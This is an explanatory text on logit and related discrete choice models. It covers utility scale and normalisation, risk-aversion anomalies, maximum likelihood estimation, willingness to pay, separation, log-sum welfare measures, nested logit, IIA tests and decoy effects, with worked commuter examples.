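Even when the formula is right, choices leave two things about it undetermined. One is the level of utility. Add the same number k to the systematic utility of every option on the menu:

exp(V(i) + k) / (sum of exp(V(j) + k)) = exp(k) · exp(V(i)) / (exp(k) · sum of exp(V(j))) = P(i)

The factor exp(k) cancels, so no probability changes. The same holds without the logit formula, because adding k to every utility doesn't change which option has the highest.

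Analysts therefore set one option's constant to zero and measure the others relative to it. Heiss does this in an article on logit models by including constants for all options but one.

A chooser's age has the same problem, because it doesn't differ between the bus and the car. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, solves it by adding a term for age to the bus's utility alone. If the coefficient of that term is 0.02 per year, being 30 years older raises the bus's utility relative to the car's by 0.6, as much as cutting 7.5 minutes from the bus trip. The coefficient measures only this relative effect, so we can't tell from the choices whether older people like buses more or cars less.

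In a logit model, a commuter who dreads every trip and one who enjoys every trip have the same choice probabilities if the differences in utility between their options are the same.

### Only ratios of coefficients count

The unit of utility is the other thing that choices leave open. The commuter picks option i over option j when

V(i) + e(i) > V(j) + e(j)

Multiplying both sides by the same positive number never reverses the inequality, so if every coefficient and the spread of the random term double, she makes the same choices.

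In the logit model, let the random term have s times the spread of the standard Gumbel distribution. Its variance is then s² · π²/6, which TFResource's *Chapter 4 The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook for transport modellers, writes with μ in place of 1/s. The choice probabilities become

P(i) = exp(V(i)/s) / (sum of exp(V(j)/s))

Each coefficient b enters the choice probabilities only as b/s, where s is the scale of the random part of utility. The usual model sets s to 1, so the software's estimate of b is actually an estimate of b/s. The scale cancels in a ratio of two coefficients, which is why economists report ratios such as willingness to pay.

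Take two new commuters, Clara and David. Clara's coefficients are 0.16 per minute saved and −0.60 per dollar. David's are half as large, 0.08 and −0.30. Both value a minute at 0.16/0.60 = 0.08/0.30 = 27 cents, or $16 an hour, yet they choose differently:

| What the faster trip offers | Clara's lead in utility | Chance that Clara pays | David's lead in utility | Chance that David pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
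| 10 minutes saved for $2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 55% |
| 20 minutes saved for $2 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 10 minutes saved for $4 | −0.8 | 31% | −0.4 | 40% |

Clara and David both value ten minutes at $2.67. Clara pays more often than David when the price is below that and less often when it is above. An observer who saw them only at $2 might conclude that Clara values her time more, and one who saw them only at $4 might conclude the opposite.

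We can equivalently describe David as having Clara's coefficients and a random term with twice the spread. No amount of data on their choices can show whether he cares half as much about both time and money or his choices have twice as much unobserved variation, because the two descriptions give the same choice probabilities for every menu.

Raw coefficients therefore can't be compared between groups of people or between models of the same data. If the analyst adds a variable for rain and it explains a quarter of the variance of the old random term, the standard deviation of what remains falls by 13%, and the other coefficients grow by about 15% even though nobody's tastes have changed. To compare coefficients between datasets, the analyst needs a multiplier like the μ in the Japanese railway study.

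The scale itself matters for some purposes. If the price of saving ten minutes rises from $2 to $3, Clara's probability of paying falls by 15 percentage points and David's by 7. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to forecast how many passengers would leave if fares rose.

With a language model, the experimenter can set the scale directly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) have models answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) that names an option. The choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly, with the model's token scores as systematic utility and its temperature setting as s. Doubling the temperature leaves the scores unchanged but halves every coefficient an analyst would estimate from the answers.

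### Testing whether groups differ in taste or in scale

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned market researchers that they were overlooking this inverse relation between the unit of utility and the variance of the random term. They test whether two groups' coefficients differ only by a common multiplier. If so, plotting one group's coefficients against the other's should give a straight line through the origin, up to sampling error.

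In this invented example, an analyst has estimated three coefficients, for minutes, dollars and changes of vehicle, in each of two cities. The test compares log-likelihoods, where a model's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the observed choices together. A higher value means a better fit.

| Model | Numbers estimated | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients for each city | 6 | −1,130.0 |
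| Same coefficients, but a multiplier for the second city | 4 | −1,131.2 |
| Same coefficients and no multiplier | 3 | −1,139.0 |

Requiring the cities to share the same coefficients up to a multiplier lowers the log-likelihood by 1.2. Statisticians double this loss and compare it with a threshold, which is 5.99 at the 5% level when the model has two fewer parameters. The doubled loss is 2.4, so the data are compatible with equal tastes. Removing the multiplier lowers the log-likelihood by another 7.8, or 15.6 when doubled, which is far above the threshold of 3.84 for one parameter. The analyst concludes that the cities differ in scale. Someone who had compared only the top and bottom rows would have found a significant difference and might have attributed it to taste.

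When the cities fail the comparison in the top two rows, the multiplier loses its meaning. Suppose the coefficients are 0.16 per minute saved and −0.60 per dollar in one city, and 0.08 and −0.60 in the other. The random terms may be equally spread in both cities, with people in the second caring half as much about time. Or people in both cities may care equally about time, while those in the second care twice as much about money and have random terms with twice the spread. To say which city's random terms are more spread out, the analyst has to assume that at least one weight is the same in both.

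Researchers later applied the distinction to individuals. Mixed logit models let coefficients vary from person to person, and some researchers argued that much of this variation was only in scale, with all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller by the same factor. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model with both kinds of variation and compares it, on ten data sets, with models that have only one kind. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* makes a similar three-way comparison.

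A better fit can't settle the argument, though. A mixed logit in which all the coefficients can rise and fall together already allows for people like Clara and David. A model with a separate scale term may fit better only because it gives the coefficients a more suitable distribution. The choices do show whether the ratios of coefficients vary between people. If one commuter would pay 20 cents to save a minute and another would pay 40, their tastes differ, whatever their scales. If everyone's ratios are equal, the remaining variation could be in how strongly people care or in how noisily they choose.

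### Why risk aversion needs care

So far every coefficient has multiplied an attribute. Economists often write risk aversion instead as a parameter that sets the curvature of the utility function. Changing that parameter also changes the scale unintentionally.

The most common form is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. An amount of money x has the utility

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

or ln(x) when r is 1. At r = 0, utility is simply money. As r rises, extra dollars add less and less, and the chooser becomes less willing to gamble. The utility of a gamble is its expected utility, the average of u over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

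Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018), showed that putting this utility into a logit model can produce a strange prediction. In the working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) offer a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The gamble is worth $6.90 on average. People with r below about 0.19 prefer it, and people with a higher r prefer the $5. Anyone would expect the probability of gambling to keep falling as r rises, but the formula gives this:

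| Risk aversion r | Lead of the sure $5 in utility | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 44% |

Above r = 0.75, the model predicts that more risk-averse people gamble more often, because differences in CRRA utility shrink as r rises while the spread of the random term stays the same. The gap in utility between $1 and $5 is 4 at r = 0, 0.8 at r = 2 and only 0.25 at r = 5. A very risk-averse person still prefers the $5, but the difference is so small relative to the random term that her choice is close to a coin toss. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying u by any positive function of r would leave everyone's preferences between gambles unchanged, but it would change the logit probabilities.

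Apesteguia and Ballester proved that this reversal eventually occurs for every pair of gambles where less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. It occurs with any independent and identically distributed random terms, and also with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the other standard form of utility. As payoffs grow, it starts at levels of r ever closer to the point of indifference. Discounting future income produces the same anomaly, but mostly at implausibly high discount rates.

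An analyst who fits the model can then choose the wrong r for someone who gambles a quarter of the time, because both 0.5 and about 1.15 fit. The analyst will also find that no value of r fits someone who gambles only 10% of the time, because with this scale the probability of gambling never drops below 22%.

Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is a random parameter model, which puts the random term on r instead of on the utilities. Each time the chooser faces a menu, she draws a value of r near her own average and picks whatever is best at that value. In the example, she gambles when the draw is below 0.19. If the draws follow a logistic distribution, then

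P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(r − 0.19)))

where r is now her average and λ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. This probability can only fall as r rises. With λ = 2 it is 59% at r = 0, 25% at r = 0.75 and 3% at r = 2. In data from an experiment with 253 people, the usual model put average risk aversion at 0.66 and the random parameter model at 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, a wider gap, as the theory predicts.

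The remedy can rule out choices that people sometimes make. Every risk-averse person prefers a sure $10 to an even chance of $4 or $16, so if all the draws of r are positive, the random parameter model predicts that nobody takes the gamble. To account for the people who do, analysts often add a small probability of a random slip.

Other economists think the criticism of the usual model went too far. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, point out that extreme risk aversion can in fact weaken a preference for the safer option. For example, an even chance of $10 or $20 becomes riskier if an even chance of $15 or $25 replaces the $20. Someone who cares almost only about the worst outcome is nearly indifferent between the two gambles, since both can pay as little as $10. Keffert and Schweizer also re-estimated individual risk aversion using data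 from the same experiment as Apesteguia and Ballester. The usual model squeezed the estimates into a narrow range when everyone had the same scale, but most of its estimates agreed with those of the random parameter model once the scale could differ between people. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, similarly conclude from simulations that the distortion arises only under restrictive assumptions about the random term, such as a common scale for tasks that need different ones.

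Estimating the scale helps with the choices in the data, but predictions for other stakes can still be wrong. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, describe two people, Anne with r = 0.8 and Bob with r = 0.3, and give Anne a less noisy random term. Offered a sure $10 or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%. When all the amounts triple, Anne takes it 69% of the time and Bob 74%, so the order reverses. Tripling the amounts multiplies a difference in CRRA utility by 3^(1 − r), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, so Bob's choices become much more consistent and Anne's only a little. Keffert and Schweizer's defence doesn't cover this example, because they accept that more risk-averse people should choose a sure amount more often. Sung and Wincelberg proved that with CRRA or CARA utility, some menus produce a reversal however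 the noise differs between the two people. This holds even if the noise also varies from menu to menu, as long as it varies continuously.

Their own solution is to change the utility function. They recommend, among others, utilities that mix two CRRA or two CARA curves. Buchanan and Foster also chose their utility function with Apesteguia and Ballester's result in mind. They describe each investment by its expected return and standard deviation, and require utility to be linear in the risk-aversion parameter. The simplest formula of this kind is

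V = expected return − r × variance

One of their menus offers a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. Measured in percentage points, the riskier portfolio's utility minus the safer one's is 7 − 300r under this formula. This difference falls at a constant rate as r rises, so a more risk-averse chooser with the same scale is always less likely to choose the riskier portfolio.

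## Estimating the coefficients and turning them into prices

Once the analyst has a formula for systematic utility, they can estimate its coefficients from people's choices. Suppose a bus company offers a faster trip to work for an extra charge. It makes one offer to 100 commuters and a different offer to 100 others, and each commuter either pays or keeps the slower trip.

| Menu | What the faster trip offers | Pay | Refuse |
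|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes saved for $2 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 minutes saved for $6 | 40 | 60 |

Write a for the weight of a minute saved and b for the weight of a dollar, so that the cost coefficient is −b. The faster trip's lead in systematic utility is a × minutes − b × dollars. In a logit model this lead equals the log-odds of paying, which gives one equation per menu:

10a − 2b = ln(60/40) = 0.4055

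20a − 6b = ln(40/60) = −0.4055

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second leaves 2b = 1.216. The cost coefficient is therefore −0.608 per dollar, and the first equation then gives 0.162 per minute.

Willingness to pay for an improvement is the amount of money that cancels its effect on utility. Saving a minute adds 0.162 to a commuter's utility and paying a dollar subtracts 0.608, so the commuter would pay up to 0.162/0.608, or about $0.27, to save a minute, which is about $16 an hour. Where people don't face prices, the analyst can measure the trade-off in another attribute, such as risk. If a month without symptoms adds 0.30 to a patient's utility and each percentage point of risk subtracts 0.15, she would accept up to two extra percentage points of risk for one more month without symptoms.

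### Maximum likelihood

Solving the equations directly works here because there are two menus and two weights. With more menus, usually no pair of weights reproduces all the shares exactly. Analysts then use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that give the observed choices the highest probability. In practice they maximise the log-likelihood, which for a logit model is

LL = sum over all choices of [V(chosen option) − ln(sum of exp(V(j)) over the menu)]

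For the 200 commuters this is

LL = 60 ln P1 + 40 ln(1 − P1) + 40 ln P2 + 60 ln(1 − P2)

where P1 and P2 are the predicted probabilities of paying on the two menus. If both weights are zero, every probability is 50% and the log-likelihood is 200 × ln 0.5 = −138.63. At the estimated weights it is −134.60, and no other pair does better.

To find the maximum, the analyst differentiates the log-likelihood with respect to each coefficient. Bierlaire, in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, a course note, derives the result for any number of options. When utility is a weighted sum, the derivative for attribute k is

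sum over all choices of [x(k) of the chosen option − sum over the menu of P(j) × x(k) of option j]

The derivative is zero when the average of each attribute among the chosen options equals the average the model predicts. The 200 commuters together saved 60 × 10 + 40 × 20 = 1,400 minutes and paid 60 × $2 + 40 × $6 = $360, an average of 7 minutes and $1.80 each. The model predicts averages of 7.5 minutes and $2.00 when both weights are zero, and matches the observed 7 minutes and $1.80 at the estimated weights.

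The same condition is why the constants in the Japanese railway model guaranteed that it would match current ridership. A constant for the train is an attribute equal to 1 for the train and 0 for everything else, so its average is the train's share.

A derivative of zero could also mark a minor peak or a dip, but not in this model. With two options per menu, the curvature of the log-likelihood along any straight line through the space of coefficients is

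−(sum over all choices of P(1 − P) × h²)

where P is the probability of one of the two options and h is the change in its lead in systematic utility per unit step along the line. Neither P(1 − P) nor h² can be negative, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards. With more options, the predicted variance of the change in utility takes the place of P(1 − P) × h². Any peak is therefore the highest one. Bierlaire credits the proof to McFadden's 1974 chapter, with the condition that utility be linear in the coefficients. The proof does not cover the CRRA formula for risk aversion, because r enters it as an exponent.

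The log-likelihood can still reach its maximum along a whole line of weights instead of at a single point. This happens when h is zero for every choice, as in the earlier data in which the faster trip always cost 15 cents a minute.

The lecture notes *Discrete choice* say there is generally no explicit solution, but that the Newton–Raphson method usually finds the maximum very quickly because of this shape. At each step, the method uses the slope and curvature at the current weights to calculate where the peak would be if the log-likelihood were a parabola. In the commuter example, with both weights starting at zero, the first step gives 0.16 and 0.60 and the second gives 0.162 and 0.608.

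### Testing the formula on a third menu

Two weights can reproduce almost any pair of acceptance rates, so the perfect match on the first two menus is no evidence for the formula. A third menu can test the formula. For 15 minutes saved at $4, the predicted lead is 15 × 0.162 − 4 × 0.608 = 0, so half of the commuters should pay. If 100 new commuters get this offer, anything from 38 to 62 acceptances is compatible with the prediction at the 95% level, allowing for uncertainty in the weights and chance among the new commuters. If 75 paid, the analyst would need another formula, perhaps one in which the weight of a dollar rises with the charge.

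Because this offer is exactly halfway between the other two, the analyst can't use it to detect a missing constant. Suppose commuters are generally reluctant to pay extra charges, which the analyst should represent by a constant of −0.405 for the faster trip. With this constant, weights of 0.243 per minute and 0.811 per dollar reproduce the shares on the first two menus and predict 50% on the third, but they put the value of an hour at $18. An offer of 10 minutes for $4 would help distinguish the two formulas, since the one without a constant predicts 31% acceptance and the other predicts 23%.

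### How uncertain the price is

Another 200 commuters would not have chosen in exactly the same proportions, so the estimates would have differed. The information matrix, which designers use to compare menus, also gives the approximate size of this variation. Each menu contributes the products of its minutes and dollars, multiplied by 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. Inverting the matrix gives a variance of 0.00417 for a, a variance of 0.0521 for b and a covariance of 0.0146. The standard errors are the square roots of the variances, 0.065 for a and 0.228 for b.

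| Estimate | Value | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a minute saved | 0.162 | 0.065 | 0.036 to 0.289 |
| Weight of a dollar | 0.608 | 0.228 | 0.161 to 1.056 |

The calculation treats the 200 choices as independent. If the same 100 people had answered both menus, someone unusually keen on the faster trip in the first menu might also have been keen on the faster trip in the second, and the standard errors would need correcting.

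Both weights are quite uncertain, but their errors have a correlation of 0.99. Larger weights on both time and money fit the data almost as well, because the charges per minute on the two menus, 20 and 30 cents, are not far apart. Raising both weights together has little effect on their ratio, so the ratio is much more precise than either weight.

The usual way to calculate its standard error is the delta method, which treats a small change in the ratio as a weighted sum of the small changes in a and b. Write w for a/b. Then

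variance of w = [var(a) − 2w × cov(a, b) + w² × var(b)] / b²

For the commuters, the bracket is 0.00417 − 0.00778 + 0.00370, or about 0.00009. Dividing by 0.608² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 cents a minute, or 95 cents an hour. The 95% interval for the value of an hour is $14.10 to $17.90. An analyst who left out the covariance would report a standard error of $8.75 an hour and might conclude that the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

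Daly and Hess, in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, describe the debate about such calculations as very confused. According to Choice Modelling Academy's course slides, *Computing and reporting confidence metrics* (2025), analysts often call the delta method an approximation, but Daly, Hess and de Jong (2012) showed that it is exact in *Calculating errors for measures derived from choice modelling estimates*. This exactness applies to the variance in large samples. In a small sample, the ratio can still have a lopsided distribution, which makes an interval of plus or minus two standard errors misleading.

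The commuter data show the problem. Menu 1 offers time savings at exactly $12 an hour, so commuters who valued an hour at $12 would be equally likely to choose either option. The highest log-likelihood under this restriction is −136.62, which is 2.01 below the unrestricted maximum. Doubling the difference gives 4.03, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one restriction, so the test narrowly rejects $12. The values that pass this test run from about $12.30 to $17.90. The upper end of this interval agrees with the delta method's, but the lower end is almost $2 below the delta method's.

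Carson and Czajkowski (2019) go further and argue that calculating willingness to pay as a ratio is itself a substantive problem. The usual theory gives the estimated cost coefficient a normal distribution, which always allows values close to zero. Dividing by such values gives enormous prices, and the ratio has no finite variance for a standard error to estimate. In the commuter example, the normal distribution implies only a 0.4% probability that the cost coefficient has the wrong sign, so the delta method is still usable as a rough guide, though it would not be if the coefficient were estimated less precisely.

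### Fit and usefulness

We can use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the attributes explain the choices better than chance. The log-likelihood rises from −138.63 with both weights at zero to −134.60 at the estimates. Twice the gain is 8.05, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two weights. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a gain at least this large would occur about 1.8% of the time.

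To express the gain on a scale from 0 to 1, many analysts report McFadden's likelihood ratio index, also known as a pseudo-R-squared:

1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood of the baseline) = 1 − 134.60/138.63 = 0.029

SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* defines the baseline as a model with only a constant. Here that model gives every commuter a 50% chance of paying, because half of the 200 commuters paid.

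The model reproduces both acceptance rates exactly, so no other formula based on the minutes and dollars could give a higher index on these data. The index is still only 0.03, which would suggest a poor fit if it were the R-squared of an ordinary regression. It is low because the commuters split 60 to 40, and even someone who knew the true probabilities could not predict such choices with much confidence. If 10,000 commuters had seen each menu and split in the same way, the index would still be 0.029, but the standard error of the value of time would have fallen from 95 cents to less than 10.

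A low index matters more for predicting which individual commuters will pay than for estimating the average price of time. Estimating the average requires precise coefficients, which an analyst can get from noisy choices by collecting enough of them. The index also depends on the menus, since adding a few obviously good and bad offers would raise it without providing much information about the trade-off.

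### When the choices are too consistent

Now suppose that one commuter, Elena, sees each of the first two menus ten times. She pays on menu 1 every time and refuses on menu 2 every time. The weights of 0.162 and 0.608 give each of these choices a probability of 60%. Multiplying both weights by the same number keeps the value of an hour at $16 and improves the fit:

| Weights multiplied by | Probability of each observed choice | Log-likelihood of all 20 choices |
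|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −10.22 |
| 5 | 88.4% | −2.47 |
| 10 | 98.3% | −0.34 |
| 20 | 99.97% | −0.006 |

The log-likelihood approaches zero without reaching it, so there is no best pair of weights. Statisticians call this separation. It occurs when, under some set of weights, no rejected option ranks above the chosen one and at least one ranks below it. It is likely with AI systems that give nearly the same answer every time.

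The direction in which the weights grow is not unique either. The fit also approaches perfection if the value of an hour is $13 or $17. Elena must value an hour at more than $12 because she always pays on menu 1, and at less than $18 because she always refuses on menu 2. These bounds require only that she is more likely than not to make each choice. Ten identical answers support this well, because someone with even odds would give a particular answer ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. A third menu can narrow the range. If she always pays $4 for 15 minutes, she values an hour at between $16 and $18.

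If she pays for this third offer on only five of ten occasions, she must be indifferent to it, and an hour is worth $16. The two weights still have no finite estimates, because larger weights keep improving the fit on menus 1 and 2. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) explains that analysts can often estimate such combinations of coefficients even when the coefficients are infinite. According to the paper, meaningful estimation is impossible when a binary choice model separates the data completely, as with Elena's first two menus. The bounds of $12 and $18 are still informative, but they aren't an estimate.

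Software may not warn users that a coefficient estimate does not exist. Mugnier (2020), in *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, invented records of ten people over three periods in which a person chose option 1 exactly when an attribute was above 0.5. The ordinary logit command in Stata, a statistics program, reported that the attribute predicted the data perfectly. A related command, for repeated choices by the same people, instead returned a coefficient of 592, with a standard error of about 855 million and a pseudo-R-squared of 1, the highest possible fit.

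Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give a single necessary and sufficient condition for the likelihood to have a finite maximum in a wide family of models that includes logit and probit. For choice data, the analyst subtracts the attributes of each rejected option from those of the chosen option. The condition is that these differences overlap, meaning that any shift in the weights that favours some of the observed choices works against others. The analyst can check this with a linear program before estimating the model.

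Separation is common when analysts fit a model to one person at a time. *Using Firth's method for model estimation and market segmentation* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2019) examines choices between packages of pay, bonuses, holidays and flexible hours. Each of 448 people chose from 12 menus of three packages, and the researchers tried to estimate eight coefficients per person. Separation prevented this for 386 people, or 86%. It can also affect larger groups. The paper cites a badly designed experiment with eight menus in which separation would occur 20% of the time with 100 respondents and 4% with 200.

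### Penalties that keep the estimates finite

The most common remedies subtract a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood, or add a bonus for moderate ones. The statistician David Firth proposed a method in 1993 that maximises

LL + ½ ln(determinant of the information matrix)

As the weights grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the determinant shrinks towards zero and its logarithm falls without limit. This fall outweighs the small remaining improvement in fit. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) discusses the method as a way to handle separation and proves that similar penalties give finite estimates in other two-outcome models. In Bayesian terms, the bonus is a Jeffreys prior, a standard way of weighting the possible coefficients before seeing the data.

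With two menus and two weights, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half an acceptance and half a refusal to each menu. Elena's record becomes 10.5 to 0.5 on menu 1, or odds of 21 to 1, and 0.5 to 10.5 on menu 2. Solving the two equations with these odds gives weights of 1.22 per minute and 4.57 per dollar, which again imply that an hour is worth $16. Values of $13 or $17 would fit her choices just as well, and the method gives $16 only because it adds the same half-choices to both menus.

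Ridge estimation subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood, equal to a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients. If the analyst subtracts half of that sum, Elena's estimated value of an hour is about $15.20 when the data record money in dollars and about $15.60 when they record it in cents. The money coefficient is a hundred times smaller in cents, so the penalty hardly affects it. Analysts usually put the attributes on comparable scales first, but the choice of scaling also affects the estimate.

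Firth designed his method to reduce bias, since maximum likelihood tends to exaggerate coefficients in small samples. With plenty of data, the correction is tiny. It shrinks both weights by about 1% for the 200 commuters, and when Kessels and colleagues pooled all 448 people in the pay study, the two methods agreed to the third or fourth decimal place. With very little data, the penalty determines how large the coefficients are. Sablica and colleagues stress that an analyst cannot tell from a penalised estimate whether an ordinary one exists. The analyst should therefore also check for separation and, for someone like Elena, report the bounds of $12 and $18 next to any penalised figure.

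### The log-sum

Willingness to pay for a minute prices one attribute. A city that cuts a fare or opens a line needs to know what the whole change is worth to people, who may switch in response. *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models* (Small and Rosen, 1981) gave economists a way to calculate this.

The calculation starts from the utility of the option that a person actually chooses, which is the largest utility on the menu. With Gumbel random terms, the probability that every option's utility is at most x is a product of double exponentials, which collapses into one:

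exp(−exp(−x) × sum of exp(V(j))) = exp(−exp(−(x − S))), where S = ln(sum of exp(V(j)))

The largest utility therefore has a Gumbel distribution too, shifted by S, and its average is S + 0.58. S is known as the log-sum. A change in S measures the average gain in utility, and dividing by the weight of a dollar turns it into money:

average gain = (S after − S before) / b

The constant 0.58 cancels, as does anything added to all the utilities.

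Suppose the bus company cuts the price of saving 10 minutes from $2 to $1. With the slower trip's utility set to zero, S rises from ln(1 + exp(0.405)) = 0.916 to ln(1 + exp(1.014)) = 1.323. The gain of 0.407, divided by 0.608, is 67 cents per commuter. We can check this with simple arithmetic. Of every 100 commuters, 60 were already paying $2 for the faster trip, and each saves a full dollar. About 13 more switch to the faster trip and gain less than a dollar each, because they preferred the slower one at $2. The average gain must therefore be between 60 and 73 cents.

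Dividing by a single b assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person before and after the change, whichever option she chooses. Rosen and Small explicitly assumed that people spend a negligible part of their income on transport, as Jara-Diaz and Videla (1989) point out. This is reasonable for a $1 fare cut but much less so for a car, or for medical treatment that costs a third of someone's income, because such a large purchase makes every remaining dollar matter more. *The Intuition Behind Income Effects of Price Changes in Discrete Choice Models* (Batley and Dekker, 2019) identifies three independent assumptions behind the measure: each person buys exactly one unit, a dollar is worth the same whichever option she chooses, and its worth doesn't change with the options' prices. When spending responds to income in a more complicated way, Batley and Dekker propose an approximation to the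 compensating variation, the amount of money that would leave a person as well off as before the change.

Adding up different people's gains raises a separate problem. If the weight of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, as in the earlier example, a city that ranks projects by total dollars will count a minute saved for someone earning $120,000 four times as much as a minute saved for someone earning $30,000.

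The log-sum also counts the random term as a benefit. If the company listed the $2 faster trip twice under different names, S would rise from 0.916 to ln(1 + 2 × 1.5) = 1.386, an apparent gain of 77 cents per commuter from an option they already had. The formula gives the duplicate its own independent random term, so it treats the duplicate as another chance of finding a trip that suits the commuter.

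## Similar options and differing choosers

Duplicates also distort the logit model's predictions of what people will choose.

Take the logit probabilities of two options, i and j, on the same menu. They have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(V(i)) / exp(V(j)) = exp(V(i) − V(j))

In the logit model, the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options. This is Luce's property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it is why the new train in the earlier example took 31% of the drivers and 31% of the bus passengers. *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models* (Steenburgh, 2008) gives the example of a new laptop. Under IIA, the new laptop takes customers from each existing laptop in proportion to that laptop's share, whatever features the new one has.

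### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known counterexample comes from McFadden's 1974 chapter. In the version Bierlaire presents to students in *Nested logit models*, a car and a red bus take the same time, so half of the commuters choose each. A blue bus is then added, identical to the red one except for its colour. The logit formula now gives each option one third, which implies that a third of the drivers switch to a bus. We would expect half of the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

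The error comes from the random terms. A commuter with a bad knee dislikes the walk to the stop whatever the colour of the bus, so her random terms for the two buses should be almost equal. The logit model draws them independently, so it overstates the probability that at least one bus has a higher utility than the car.

The nested logit model corrects this by letting similar options share part of their random terms. The analyst first sorts the options into groups, called nests. With the buses in one nest and the car on its own, write

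N = sum over the buses of exp(V(bus) / λ)

The probabilities are then

P(any bus) = N^λ / (exp(V(car)) + N^λ)

P(a particular bus, given that she takes a bus) = exp(V(that bus) / λ) / N

The dissimilarity parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and the random terms of two buses have a correlation of 1 − λ². If all systematic utilities are zero, N is 2 and the buses' joint share is 2^λ / (1 + 2^λ).

| λ | Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus | Both buses |
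|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 29% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 48% | 26% | 52% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

At λ = 1 the model is the ordinary logit. Smaller values also correct the log-sum. If the two listings of the $2 faster trip share a nest, the apparent 77-cent gain from listing it twice falls to 37 cents at λ = 0.5 and vanishes as λ approaches 0.

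IIA still holds between options in the same nest. The analyst also has to choose the nests, and the right choice is not always obvious. A train resembles a bus because passengers share it and have to walk to it, but it may be closer to a car in speed and comfort.

### Testing for IIA

In a choice experiment, the analyst can test IIA by offering some people the car and the red bus, offering others all three options, and comparing the odds of car against red bus in the two groups. Researchers can do the same with a language model. In observational data, the menu often never changes, so this comparison is impossible. In *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, McFadden and Hausman (1984) noted that most analysts understood the implications of IIA but assumed it held, and offered two convenient ways to test it.

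The more popular test removes an option from the data. The analyst estimates the coefficients from everyone's choices, then drops one option together with all the people who chose it, and estimates them again. Under IIA, the two sets of estimates should differ only by sampling error. For a single coefficient b, the test statistic is

(b from the smaller menu − b from the full menu)² / (variance of b from the smaller menu − variance of b from the full menu)

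A value above 3.84 rejects IIA at the 5% level. The denominator should be positive because discarding data makes an estimate less precise, but both variances are estimates, so their difference can be negative.

Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found 276 studies that had applied the test, with 433 results in total. About 16% of the reported values were negative, and most researchers took these as support for IIA, as McFadden and Hausman had suggested. Cheng and Long (2007) did the same in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, where they simulated the three most commonly discussed tests.

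Vijverberg's simulations show that a negative value means little. In one with 1,000 choosers and three options, 41% of the values were negative even though IIA was true. When the random terms of two options had a correlation of 0.75, so IIA was false, the test rejected IIA in only 7% of samples, compared with the 5% it would have rejected if IIA were true. Vijverberg attributes the fault to the usual way of calculating the variance for the smaller menu. It treats the people who chose from that menu as a fixed group, though in another sample some of them would have picked the dropped option.

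A corrected version of the test, which calculates both variances from the full-menu estimates, rejected IIA about as often as it should when IIA was true. It also detected violations better, but with 1,000 choosers it still missed more than 70% of them in two of Vijverberg's three datasets. Failing to reject IIA in a sample of this size is therefore weak evidence that IIA holds.

### Decoys

The red and blue buses contradict the logit formula but not the idea that people maximise utility. Other patterns of choice contradict both. Suppose that half of commuters drive, which takes 20 minutes and costs $5, and half take the bus, which takes 40 minutes and costs $2. A taxi firm then offers a 20-minute trip for $8. The car dominates the taxi because it is as fast and costs less. If 60% of commuters now drive, the taxi has acted as a decoy, making the car more popular.

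No random utility model with stable utilities can produce this result. In such a model, each commuter has a ranking of the three options when she chooses. If she picks the car from all three, she ranks it first, so she would also have picked it if only the car and the bus had been available. Everyone who drives when there is a taxi would therefore have driven without one, so adding the taxi can reduce the number of drivers but not increase it.

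The argument doesn't depend on how rankings vary between commuters or from day to day. It applies to logit, probit and nested logit models, even with correlated random terms or differing coefficients.

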